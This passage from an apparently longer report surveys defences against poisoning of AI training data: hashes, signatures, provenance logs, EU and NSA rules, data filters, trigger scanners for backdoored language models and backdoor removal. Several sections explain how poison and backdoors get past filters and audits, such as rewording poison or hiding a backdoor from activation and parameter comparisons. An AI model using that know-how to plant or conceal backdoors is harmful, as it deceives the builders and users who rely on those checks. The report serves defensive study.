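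Few of those changes were probably attacks, because websites often re-encode, crop or resize their pictures. Only about 1% of the images on the list, or roughly 34,000, were at expired domains in 2022. The check therefore discards about 50 images for each one that a buyer of expired domains could have replaced. It catches every swapped image but also discards about 62% of the images that weren't swapped.

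A user who downloads sooner should lose less, but it isn't clear how much less. For LAION-400M, the researchers had no original files, so they compared features extracted by an image model. After five months, 175 million of the 408 million images differed from the originals, and after nine months 183 million did. Since the number hardly grew, some of the difference may come from how people made the copies rather than from changes on the web.

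A perceptual hash loses less data because it stays nearly the same when a picture changes only slightly. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match a perceptual hash. Clean-label poison may match without being designed to, because its changes are so small.

Hash checks reject large amounts of harmless data only when users download from the live web. Files in the builder's own storage should not change, so checking their hashes before each training run rejects almost no harmless data.

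Hashes are also useful only if someone checks them. Of the original ten datasets, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of face pictures, already had cryptographic hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each collection and found that only one script per collection could verify the hashes.

### Signatures and snapshots

An attacker who breaks into a publisher's server could replace both a file and its hash, and the check would still pass. A digital signature prevents this because the attacker can't produce a valid one for the changed file without the publisher's private key. The publisher uses that key to compute the signature from the hash, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A valid signature is therefore evidence of the file's origin as well as its integrity, although it shows only that the signer had the key, not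 who the signer was.

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises the data sign the revision. Before each training run, the builder should verify the database's certificate and, if that fails, stop the run and audit the data. These steps stop people without a key from altering stored data unnoticed. An insider with a key can still sign poisoned data, but doing so leaves evidence. Most of the added work is managing keys, since anyone who steals one can sign anything.

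A compromised publisher could also send one customer a poisoned list and everyone else a clean one, with valid signatures on both. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of what publishers release, similar to the logs that record website certificates, so that users can confirm they all received the same list. The log wouldn't help if everyone received the same poisoned list.

A signed snapshot of Wikipedia still contains any bad edit that nobody had undone when the snapshot was taken. Vandalism on the English edition took 2.5 hours to detect on average. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them (1 − 2.5/24), unless the attacker used extra accounts to keep restoring the edit.

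Their other proposal is to hold the snapshot back for a day. This is safe only if the publisher ignores changes from everyone except trusted editors during that time. Otherwise an attacker could use the delay to delete genuine text. Neither method stops an edit too subtle for the editors to recognise as wrong.

### Comparing dated copies of the same page

A builder who can't change how a site makes its snapshots can still compare them, for example by accepting only passages that appear in two successive copies of Wikipedia. An attacker who relies on timing then has to get the same edit into both copies. Carlini and colleagues estimated a 6.5% success rate for a single try, so two tries would both succeed about 0.4% of the time (0.065²) if they were independent. This method delays all new text by one snapshot, and it misses any edit that nobody notices, because that edit will be in both copies.

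Comparing copies can also reduce the data lost to hash checks. Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks by looking for domains where both the pictures and the registration had changed. Among domains with more than ten images on the 3.3-million-image list, only three had both changes. One belonged to the speculator who showed advertisements. The other two still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded their pictures.

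A builder could therefore discard changed pictures only where the domain also seems to have changed hands, and would probably lose far fewer than 1.8 million pictures. This rule would miss an attacker who hacked a site without buying it, or an owner who decided to serve poisoned pictures. Registration records are also an imperfect guide to ownership, as the two false alarms show.

### Recording who made an item and what happened to it

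Data changes many times between download and training, as software crops pictures, extracts text and removes duplicates. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping a signed log to which people can only add entries, so that nobody can alter the data without leaving a trace. When someone permanently crops or resizes a picture, the new version gets its own entry with a note of the change.

The log records poisoned data from outside like any other data, so it doesn't stop the poison from getting in, but it helps once somebody has found a poisoned item. If spot checks expose a dishonest contractor, for example, the builder can use the log to find the contractor's other submissions and every version made from them. Recording which model produced each synthetic dataset is also the main protection against traits that pass between models through unrelated data. The builder has to store every version,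 which takes space and conflicts with any duty to delete old data.

Content credentials attach a similar record to a picture or video itself. They follow a standard called C2PA, after the industry coalition that maintains it. A camera or editing program adds signed information about who made the file, which tools they used and what they changed. If someone then alters the picture without updating the record, the two no longer match. This makes it hard to pass off a doctored photograph as a news agency's original.

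The NSA guidance recommends these credentials but warns that they don't establish whether content is true. An artist could run a picture through Nightshade and then sign it, and the credentials would correctly name the artist. Someone can also strip the credentials from a file, so their absence isn't a sign that the file is poisoned. A builder who required them would have to exclude every picture published without them.

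### Restricting the data to trusted publishers

Another option is to collect data only from a list of approved publishers. This stops attackers who register a new domain and wait for a crawler, but not those who can add text to an approved site, for example by commenting under an article, editing Wikipedia or paying for a sponsored article. An approved domain may also expire and be bought by someone else while it is still on the list. Several approved domains may belong to the same company.

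Accepting data only from a short list of trusted sources can exclude an enormous amount of text. Wikipedia, an obvious candidate for such a list, supplied only a tiny share of Dolma 3, and some publishers a builder would want to include now block crawlers. A short list therefore suits a medical or legal knowledge base better than pretraining.

There is also no agreed way to choose the publishers. Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". The NSA guidance recommends that builders use authoritative sources wherever possible. It describes judgements about which domains to trust as insufficient for crawled web pages, and recommends accepting an item from those pages only if it appears on many different sites.

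### How often the records are missing or wrong

All these procedures depend on good records. Most audits of public datasets have checked licences, which are not direct evidence of poisoning. But a licence is one of the easiest facts to pass on with a dataset, so a publisher who has lost it has probably also lost track of who contributed the data.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of them. After searching the original papers and repositories by hand, they still found none for 31%. Of the 432 datasets they identified as restricting commercial use, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to it and gave no licence for another 217. Contributors had often mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

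The datasets' origins were also hard to recover because people had repackaged them so many times. Volunteers had to read about 500 papers to work out where the text came from, and for 7% of the datasets the only source given in the papers was the web.

New datasets were already more likely to have a licence by then. Of those released in 2023, 12% had none, compared with roughly 50% to 80% in the years before 2022. But there is no sign of a similar improvement across public datasets in general. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag, though this isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figure of 69%, which covered only popular fine-tuning datasets.

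Records are even scarcer for models. Makers declare the training datasets for only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit by the same team, found 12,514 dataset names declared for popular models and the models they were built from. The researchers could match only 10,193 of these names to a dataset on the site. A builder who wanted to check the data behind the rest, nearly a fifth of the names, would not know where to find it.

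The later audit followed 232,270 paths from a dataset, through a model, to a finished application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Of the paths that started with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% led to a model with a definite licence, so the missing licence was often invisible further along. One popular language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a standard open licence and is part of 1,656 applications. Its makers declare 21 training datasets, nine of which have no licence.

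A clear label on a model is therefore weak evidence that anyone knows where its data came from. But a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its data lacked, so documenting a few widely used datasets, such as ImageNet-1K and The Pile, would fix many of these cases at once.

### What official bodies ask for

The NSA's guidance is not legally binding. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* and encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read it.

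Besides signatures and logs, the guidance recommends that publishers attach a hash to every item in a dataset and periodically download the data again to check for changes. Users should discard anything that fails the hash check, but the guidance doesn't discuss how much data they might lose. It also recommends that users demand a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data, though this can't rule out a backdoor that nobody has found. It advises organisations that can't afford proper checks to avoid crawled web data until better infrastructure for trust exists, which would exclude many small builders from pretraining.

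The May 2025 guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. That advice looks weaker now, because Souly and colleagues found later that year that 250 poisoned documents worked just as well in a much larger dataset.

The EU's AI Act will be binding, but is less specific. Its main rules on data cover "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 10*, developers of these systems must have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data, including how they collected the data, where it came from and how they prepared it. The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

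The Commission's text of *Article 15* mentions poisoning by name and requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or pre-trained components. Neither Article 15 nor Article 10 prescribes hashes, signatures or any other technique. Article 10 doesn't cover documents that a system retrieves while in use, although Article 15 extends to inputs designed to make a model produce errors.

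Neither article applies yet. The rules for the uses listed above were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by those dates must follow the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that releases a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid both articles as long as it doesn't change the design significantly.

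## Filtering the data and testing the trained model

A builder can't tell from records of origin whether an item is poisoned, so the builder also has to examine the data itself and, after training, the model. Sanitisation is the removal of suspicious items before training. Every filter depends on an assumption about how poison differs from clean data, and an attacker who can make poison without that difference will get past the filter.

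### What the common filters assume

Outlier removal assumes that poison is unusual. The builder measures how far each item lies from the average, or from its nearest neighbours, and discards the most distant ones. This works for crude poison such as the very long dictionary e-mails, but it caught none of the face pictures with edited sunglasses. It can also discard legitimate data, because plenty of that is unusual, such as text in a rare dialect or on an obscure subject.

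Near-duplicate removal works against poisoning only if attackers repeat themselves. Builders already use it to keep a model from training on the same press release thousands of times, and it would reduce 250 copies of one poisoned page to one. Language models have made this defense much less reliable, because an attacker can use them to reword the same message many times, as with the declarations behind the download-command backdoor.

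Fluency filters discard text with high perplexity. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, say these filters target tokens that an attacker has inserted into a text. The random tokens in the 250 gibberish documents should be easy to catch. A company's name in a file path reads naturally, so a fluency filter would miss poison with that trigger. The filter would also discard unpoisoned text that is hard to predict, such as parts lists and some poetry.

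In activation clustering, the builder trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal activations for each item. A model trained on data containing the mislabelled stop signs from the BadNets experiment, for example, would recognise those signs by their yellow square, and genuine speed-limit signs by their shape and number. The activations for the speed-limit label may then fall into two groups, and the smaller is probably the poison. The method assumes that unpoisoned items with the same label form one group, which may not be true of a broad label such as "pet".

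### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned a similar idea into a score for each item. The builder trains a network on all the data, including any poison, and takes the features R(xᵢ) that it computes for every item xᵢ with a given label. The builder then subtracts the average R̄ of those features and finds the top singular direction v, the direction in which they vary most. The score is the squared projection on that direction:

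τᵢ = [(R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v]²

A builder who expects at most ε poisoned items removes the 1.5ε items with the highest scores from each label, then retrains the model from scratch.

The method works if the poisoned items have a different average from the clean ones and so stretch the data along the line between the two averages. In one of the experiments, adding mislabelled planes to the "bird" class raised the largest singular value, which measures variation in the direction in which the data vary most, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

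Tran and colleagues proved that this direction separates the groups reliably if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / p

where the μs are the two averages, p is the poisoned share, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At a share of 5%, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. If 250 of 100 million items are poisoned, they have to be about 1,550σ apart. The method can still work when the gap is smaller, but the guarantee is of little use for rare poison.

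The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with a small mark to a class of 5,000. In the main results, the filter left between 0 and 57 poisoned pictures. It did worst against the weakest backdoor, which had fooled the network on 74.2% of marked pictures. This makes sense, because the filter relies on the network having learned the mark. Even then, retraining reduced that rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned pictures. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into a broader label, "pets", the filter removed every poisoned picture with that label.

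The removal rule discards clean data even when it works perfectly. With a limit of 250 poisons, it removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the original dataset.

The poison in these experiments had wrong labels, so the network had to rely on the mark to fit them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the filter on correctly labelled poison that didn't show its trigger. The filter was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 pictures when 100 were poisoned, but for most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned ones.

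Attackers can also design poison to get past a filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022) did this for simple classifiers. They placed poisons close together, so that none looked isolated, and searched only among poisons that the filters would accept. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poison for language models survives every data-level defence they tried.

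### How filters perform against recent attacks

The best recent results come from image-text data, where a filter can compare a picture with its caption. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a small amount of poison can change a model only if many items influence it in the same way, which should leave a pattern across the dataset. For example, if an attacker gives hundreds of unrelated pictures captions about one brand, those captions will be unusually similar for such different pictures.

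TraceGuard measures six such patterns using existing public models, so the builder doesn't have to train on the suspect data first. One of them is

S(i) = (1/k) Σ (over j in N(i)) e(yᵢ) · e(yⱼ)

where N(i) contains the k = 10 pictures most similar to picture i, and e(y) is the list of features for caption y. A low value means that similar pictures have quite different captions. Other measurements look for phrases that recur across the dataset, or for a phrase whose removal makes a caption fit its picture's neighbours better. TraceGuard ranks the items in several ways and looks for those near the top of several rankings. It also decides how many to remove, without knowing how much poison there is.

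Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.44% of the poison and 5.38% of the clean data. The filter with the next highest recall removed 46.90% of the poison and 23.04% of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on the filtered data.

Catching most of the poison did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard caught 91.33% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing all of the poison lowered the rate to 1.55%, so the few items that TraceGuard missed were evidently enough to sustain the attack.

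Li, Xiao and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the filter fails. For one attack, it missed the poison at all four rates they tested below 5%. Its recall on another attack fell from 100% to 12.67% when the attacker alternated between two wordings. The filter also removed 5% to 10% of each unpoisoned dataset that came from a single source, and 20% of an unpoisoned mixture, so a builder can't treat the amount removed as evidence of an attack.

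Filters did much worse on fine-tuning text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied a contributor who wants a model to reveal other contributors' questions. In each poisoned example, the prompt requests a question on some topic, such as matrices, and the response is an ordinary question on that topic. With 50 of these examples, one model reproduced 8.84% of the other training questions almost word for word, up from 2.38% without poison.

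They then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three text anomaly detectors, each set to flag 2% of the data. They report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are poisoned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best F1 score was 0.378, from a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%. At that recall, about 61 of 100 poisoned examples would remain, and 50 were enough for the attack. A language model that judged the quality and safety of each example scored 0.024, because a request for a maths question is neither harmful nor badly written.

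### What a filter achieves when poison is rare

Suppose a builder has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The filter removes 245 of the poisoned documents, along with about 5 million clean ones. The 5 poisoned documents left are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiment. Only about one in 20,000 of the removed documents is poisoned, so having people check them isn't practical. At a minute each, it would take about 40 people a full year.

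The filter also makes the attacker's job harder. Only 2% of poisoned documents get through, so an attacker who wants 250 to pass has to place 12,500 where the builder will collect them. For web comments, at the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues measured, the attacker would have to try to comment on about 9.6 million pages instead of 190,000.

This factor of 50 no longer applies if the attacker can test drafts on the filter before posting them. A recall of 98% is also optimistic for poison this rare. In the test that varied the amount of poison, the lowest poisoning rate at which TraceGuard might have caught it was 5%, which is 20,000 times the rate in this example.

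The harm from losing 5 million clean documents depends on which documents they are. Builders of pretraining datasets already discard most of the pages they crawl, so losing another 5% at random would probably do little harm. But false positives aren't random, and a filter that tends to flag unusual text could remove most of what the dataset contains on a rare disease. One option is to apply the strictest filters only to data from sources that anyone can edit.

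### Searching a finished model for triggers

A builder who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data but can still test the model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on this problem from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that searching for triggers arguably worked best, especially as models grew. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's parameters was faster but much less effective on large models.

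The search is harder for language models because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids trying them all by looking for the trigger in the model's own output. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

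The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. It also changes the model's attention, which determines how much each token influences the others, so that the trigger's tokens interact mostly with one another and the rest of the prompt has little effect. The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In one small model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

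The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen is a small sample, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance of raising no false alarms. Microsoft warns in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner needs the model's files and works less well when the planted output varies, as with insecure code. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves.

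A scanner called BAIT searches for the attacker's planted output instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts. If the token begins a planted output, the model completes that output whatever the prompt; otherwise, the continuations vary. This method can't detect a planted opinion that the model expresses differently each time.

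An auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about can search for its trigger more directly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never found it.

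The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers always put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. A real auditor might try every single token but couldn't list every phrase. False hits were also common. In one model that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, the median token unrelated to the trigger still got a harmful answer 53% of the time. The auditor would learn that the model was unsafe, but not that anyone had poisoned it.

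Triggers that consist of a situation or an idea are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers, such as the year being 2028, by starting from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

People disagree about whether an auditor can find a backdoor without knowing what it does. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that this is impossible for a well-made backdoor, partly because ordinary models have many similar behaviours. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" act much like a trigger when they make a model answer in Spanish, but this behaviour is legitimate. The Microsoft scanner is a partial counterexample because it needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. However, it works best on backdoors with fixed outputs, which few legitimate instructions produce.

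### Reading a model's activations and parameters

A builder can watch for signs that a backdoor has become active instead of searching for the trigger in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations. The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probe still scored a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that this result may not hold for other families of models, or for a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade the probe.

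Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model with one they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The score for a new prompt x is the remaining difference, added up over the layers l:

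s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(x) in the matched model − h_l(x) in the suspect‖

where h_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l. In eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 4.8 and 67 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts that come close to it. For example, a model that quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter might also react slightly to a calm question about the books. Prompts like this scored only 0.7 to 15 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, so some would be hard to notice. The researchers also chose to include a few groups of related prompts in the test, arguing that any large collection would contain them.

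Comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from can show directly what the fine-tuning changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtract the old parameters from the new ones, find the main directions of the difference, and translate each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Their best method put a word that identified the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. An auditor would not know which word to look for, as the researchers did, and would have to recognise it among unrelated ones.

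The researchers trained some of the backdoored models to behave like the original on ordinary prompts, which hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or activations. They hid it from methods that compare parameters by reordering a model's internal units, which doesn't change what the model does. No single method withstood both tricks. But both require control of the training run or the finished model, so they threaten people who download models from strangers. A contractor who only submits poisoned examples can't use them. The builder who trained on those examples also has the original model to compare with, which a victim of poisoned pretraining data may not have.

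### Removing a backdoor from a trained model

Further training on clean data often fails to remove a suspected backdoor when the builder doesn't know the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it not to, made the backdoors harder to detect, so a builder should test for a backdoor before trying to remove it.

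*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, without knowledge of the trigger, adversarial training removed backdoors better when it altered the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Reese and colleagues still consider removing backdoors completely without damaging the model an unsolved problem.

Pruning deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor occupies fewer of them than the model's general abilities do. Hughes and colleagues deleted half the attention components of models with a backdoor that stopped them refusing harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For a backdoor that made answers negative, deleting 90% of the network raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge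 score fell to the level of guessing.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger, and tested whether removing only the parts that respond to the trigger stops the behaviour. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but switching off such a feature didn't necessarily stop the switch in language. Other features, which carry information from layer to layer, could suppress it. Finding them required prompts with the trigger, so the method can't help a builder who only suspects poisoning. If the builder knows which data is poisoned and has a clean earlier version of the model, it is safer to go back to that version and retrain without the poisoned data.

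Better tests can't remove all doubt about a model from an untrusted source. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing the model's outputs will reveal. For certain simple kinds of model, inspecting the parameters won't reveal it either. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no detector can be complete. The construction in the proof requires control over how the model is built, so an outsider who contributes only data can't carry it out.

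## Judging whether sources are independent

If neither records nor filters can settle whether an item is poisoned, a builder can still cross-check it by comparing it with what other sources report about the same thing. Agreement between sources is evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and a newspaper would print it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A report in that newspaper raises the odds that the rumour is true from 1:1 to 9:1. If a second, equally careful newspaper makes its own inquiries and prints the rumour too, the odds rise to 81:1. But if the second newspaper reprints everything in the first, it would have repeated the report whether or not the rumour was true, so the odds stay at 9:1.

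Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, turns this into a general definition. A new report Z adds nothing to the reports R that a builder already has if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where Θ is the fact in question and I measures how much Z reveals about Θ to someone who already knows R. Copying doesn't always make a report worthless. An editor who checks an agency story before running it could have dropped it, so the decision to print is some evidence.

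For protection against poisoning, sources are independent if no single actor, error or upstream text can corrupt them together.

### What a shared weakness costs

Suppose a builder accepts whatever most of five sources report, and each source has a 5% chance of being corrupted. If they fail separately, the chance that at least three are corrupted is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

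A 1% chance of a single event that corrupts all five sources, such as a false press release they all rely on, raises the chance of a corrupted majority from 0.12% to about 1.1% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012). Adding sources then does little to reduce the risk. Going from five sources to nine lowers it from 0.12% to 0.003% if they fail separately, but only from 1.1% to 1.0% if the shared event is possible.

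The same problem affects Condorcet's jury theorem, an argument for majority voting. According to the theorem, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if its members judge independently and each does better than chance. Bara cites a 2004 analysis by Dietrich and List, who pointed out that jurors all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, even a very large jury of excellent jurors can get the verdict wrong.

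A common way to measure the loss is the effective number of sources. If the errors of n sources have a correlation of ρ between every pair, averaging the sources reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent sources. Even a thousand would count as fewer than 3.4, because the count can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

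Bara shows that the formula is exact for numerical reports whose errors are normally distributed with equal variances and equal correlations. It can be far too optimistic about rare events that corrupt all the sources at once. In the press release example, the correlation between two sources is only about 0.16, so the formula counts a hundred sources as about six independent ones. Even five independent sources with the same individual risk would have a corrupted majority 0.19% of the time, but for the hundred sources the risk is 1%. A builder should therefore estimate the chance of a shared failure directly instead of relying on a correlation.

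Bara also measured what happens when a system ignores dependence. Language-model agents repeatedly read the same synthetic document, and a program combined their reports as if each were new evidence. With one report, the program's range of likely values contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports, the range was much too narrow and contained the true value only 26.3% of the time. The agents also tended to make the same reading errors, with a correlation of 0.72, so by the formula 32 readings cancel out errors about as well as 1.4 independent ones.

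### How sources come to depend on one another

News outlets often share text openly. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many of the matching articles.

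They then classified 150 of the matched pairs, using labels that an AI assistant drafted and two of the researchers partly checked. Of these, 27 were false matches, caused by things like identical login pages. They attributed 52 of the 123 real matches to news agencies, 40 to common ownership, 22 to other syndication, eight to press releases, and one to an outlet republishing another's article. A builder who checks only ownership would therefore miss most of this dependence.

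Sources can also share an origin without sharing much text. Two datasets that draw on the same larger one, like the image collections taken from LAION-2B-en, inherit the same poison. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers that had passed an automatic check for correctness. The answers came from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. In 33.2% of them, Yuanbao cited several pages for its main claim, but they all traced back to one origin. The data are mainly Chinese and come from a single service, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

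Sources written by AI models are linked in a less visible way. Different models often make the same errors, so answers from several models are a poor substitute for several sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance, but one pair of related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

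People can pass on a model's errors too. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article from it. A tool that detects AI-generated text would not flag the article, because a person wrote it.

These links can all arise innocently, but an attacker can also create them on purpose by setting up Sybil sources, which look separate but which one actor controls. The attacker can corrupt all of them at will, so they count as one source however many there are, and the calculation with a 1% shared event doesn't apply to them.

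### Finding copiers by their mistakes

Research on truth discovery, the problem of working out which of several conflicting values is true, offers a way to detect undisclosed copying. The method in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) relies on most questions having one right answer but many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often give the same right answer, but they will rarely make the same mistake unless one copied the other.

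The table applies the formulas of Dong and colleagues to their starting settings, in which each source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source.

| Two sources give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
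| The same false answer | 0.04% | 16% | × 400 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7.2% | × 0.2 |

Before looking at the answers, Dong and colleagues assume a 20% chance that one source copies the other, or odds of 0.25. After comparing k_t shared truths, k_f shared falsehoods and k_d differences, the odds are

0.25 × 1.2^(k_t) × 400^(k_f) × 0.2^(k_d)

Two websites might cover the same ten facts, agreeing on eight and differing on two. If all eight shared answers are true, the odds of copying are 0.25 × 1.2⁸ × 0.2², or a 4% chance. If one of the eight is false, the chance is 93%.

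A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when the sources make many mistakes. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example in which two sources are each wrong 80% of the time and there are 50 possible wrong answers. One shared wrong answer then multiplies the odds of copying by about 49.

Identifying the copiers and identifying the false answers each depend on the other, so Dong and colleagues start with a guess and alternate between the two steps until the results settle. In each round, they discount the votes of likely copiers. For example, if three sources give the same answer and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked by copying, the first counts as one vote, the second as 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68² = 0.46, for a total of 2.14 votes instead of three.

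They tested this on 877 online bookstores that often disagreed about who wrote a book, and checked the results for 100 books against the names on the covers. A simple majority vote got 71% of the author lists right. Discounting copies raised this to 83%. Also giving more weight to accurate stores and allowing for similar spellings raised it to 89%. Being widely copied was no sign of accuracy, as a vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the books.

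### Where this method fails

The method needs sources that overlap on many facts. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores, fewer than 1% had at least ten books in common. Two web pages that support a single claim may have nothing else to compare.

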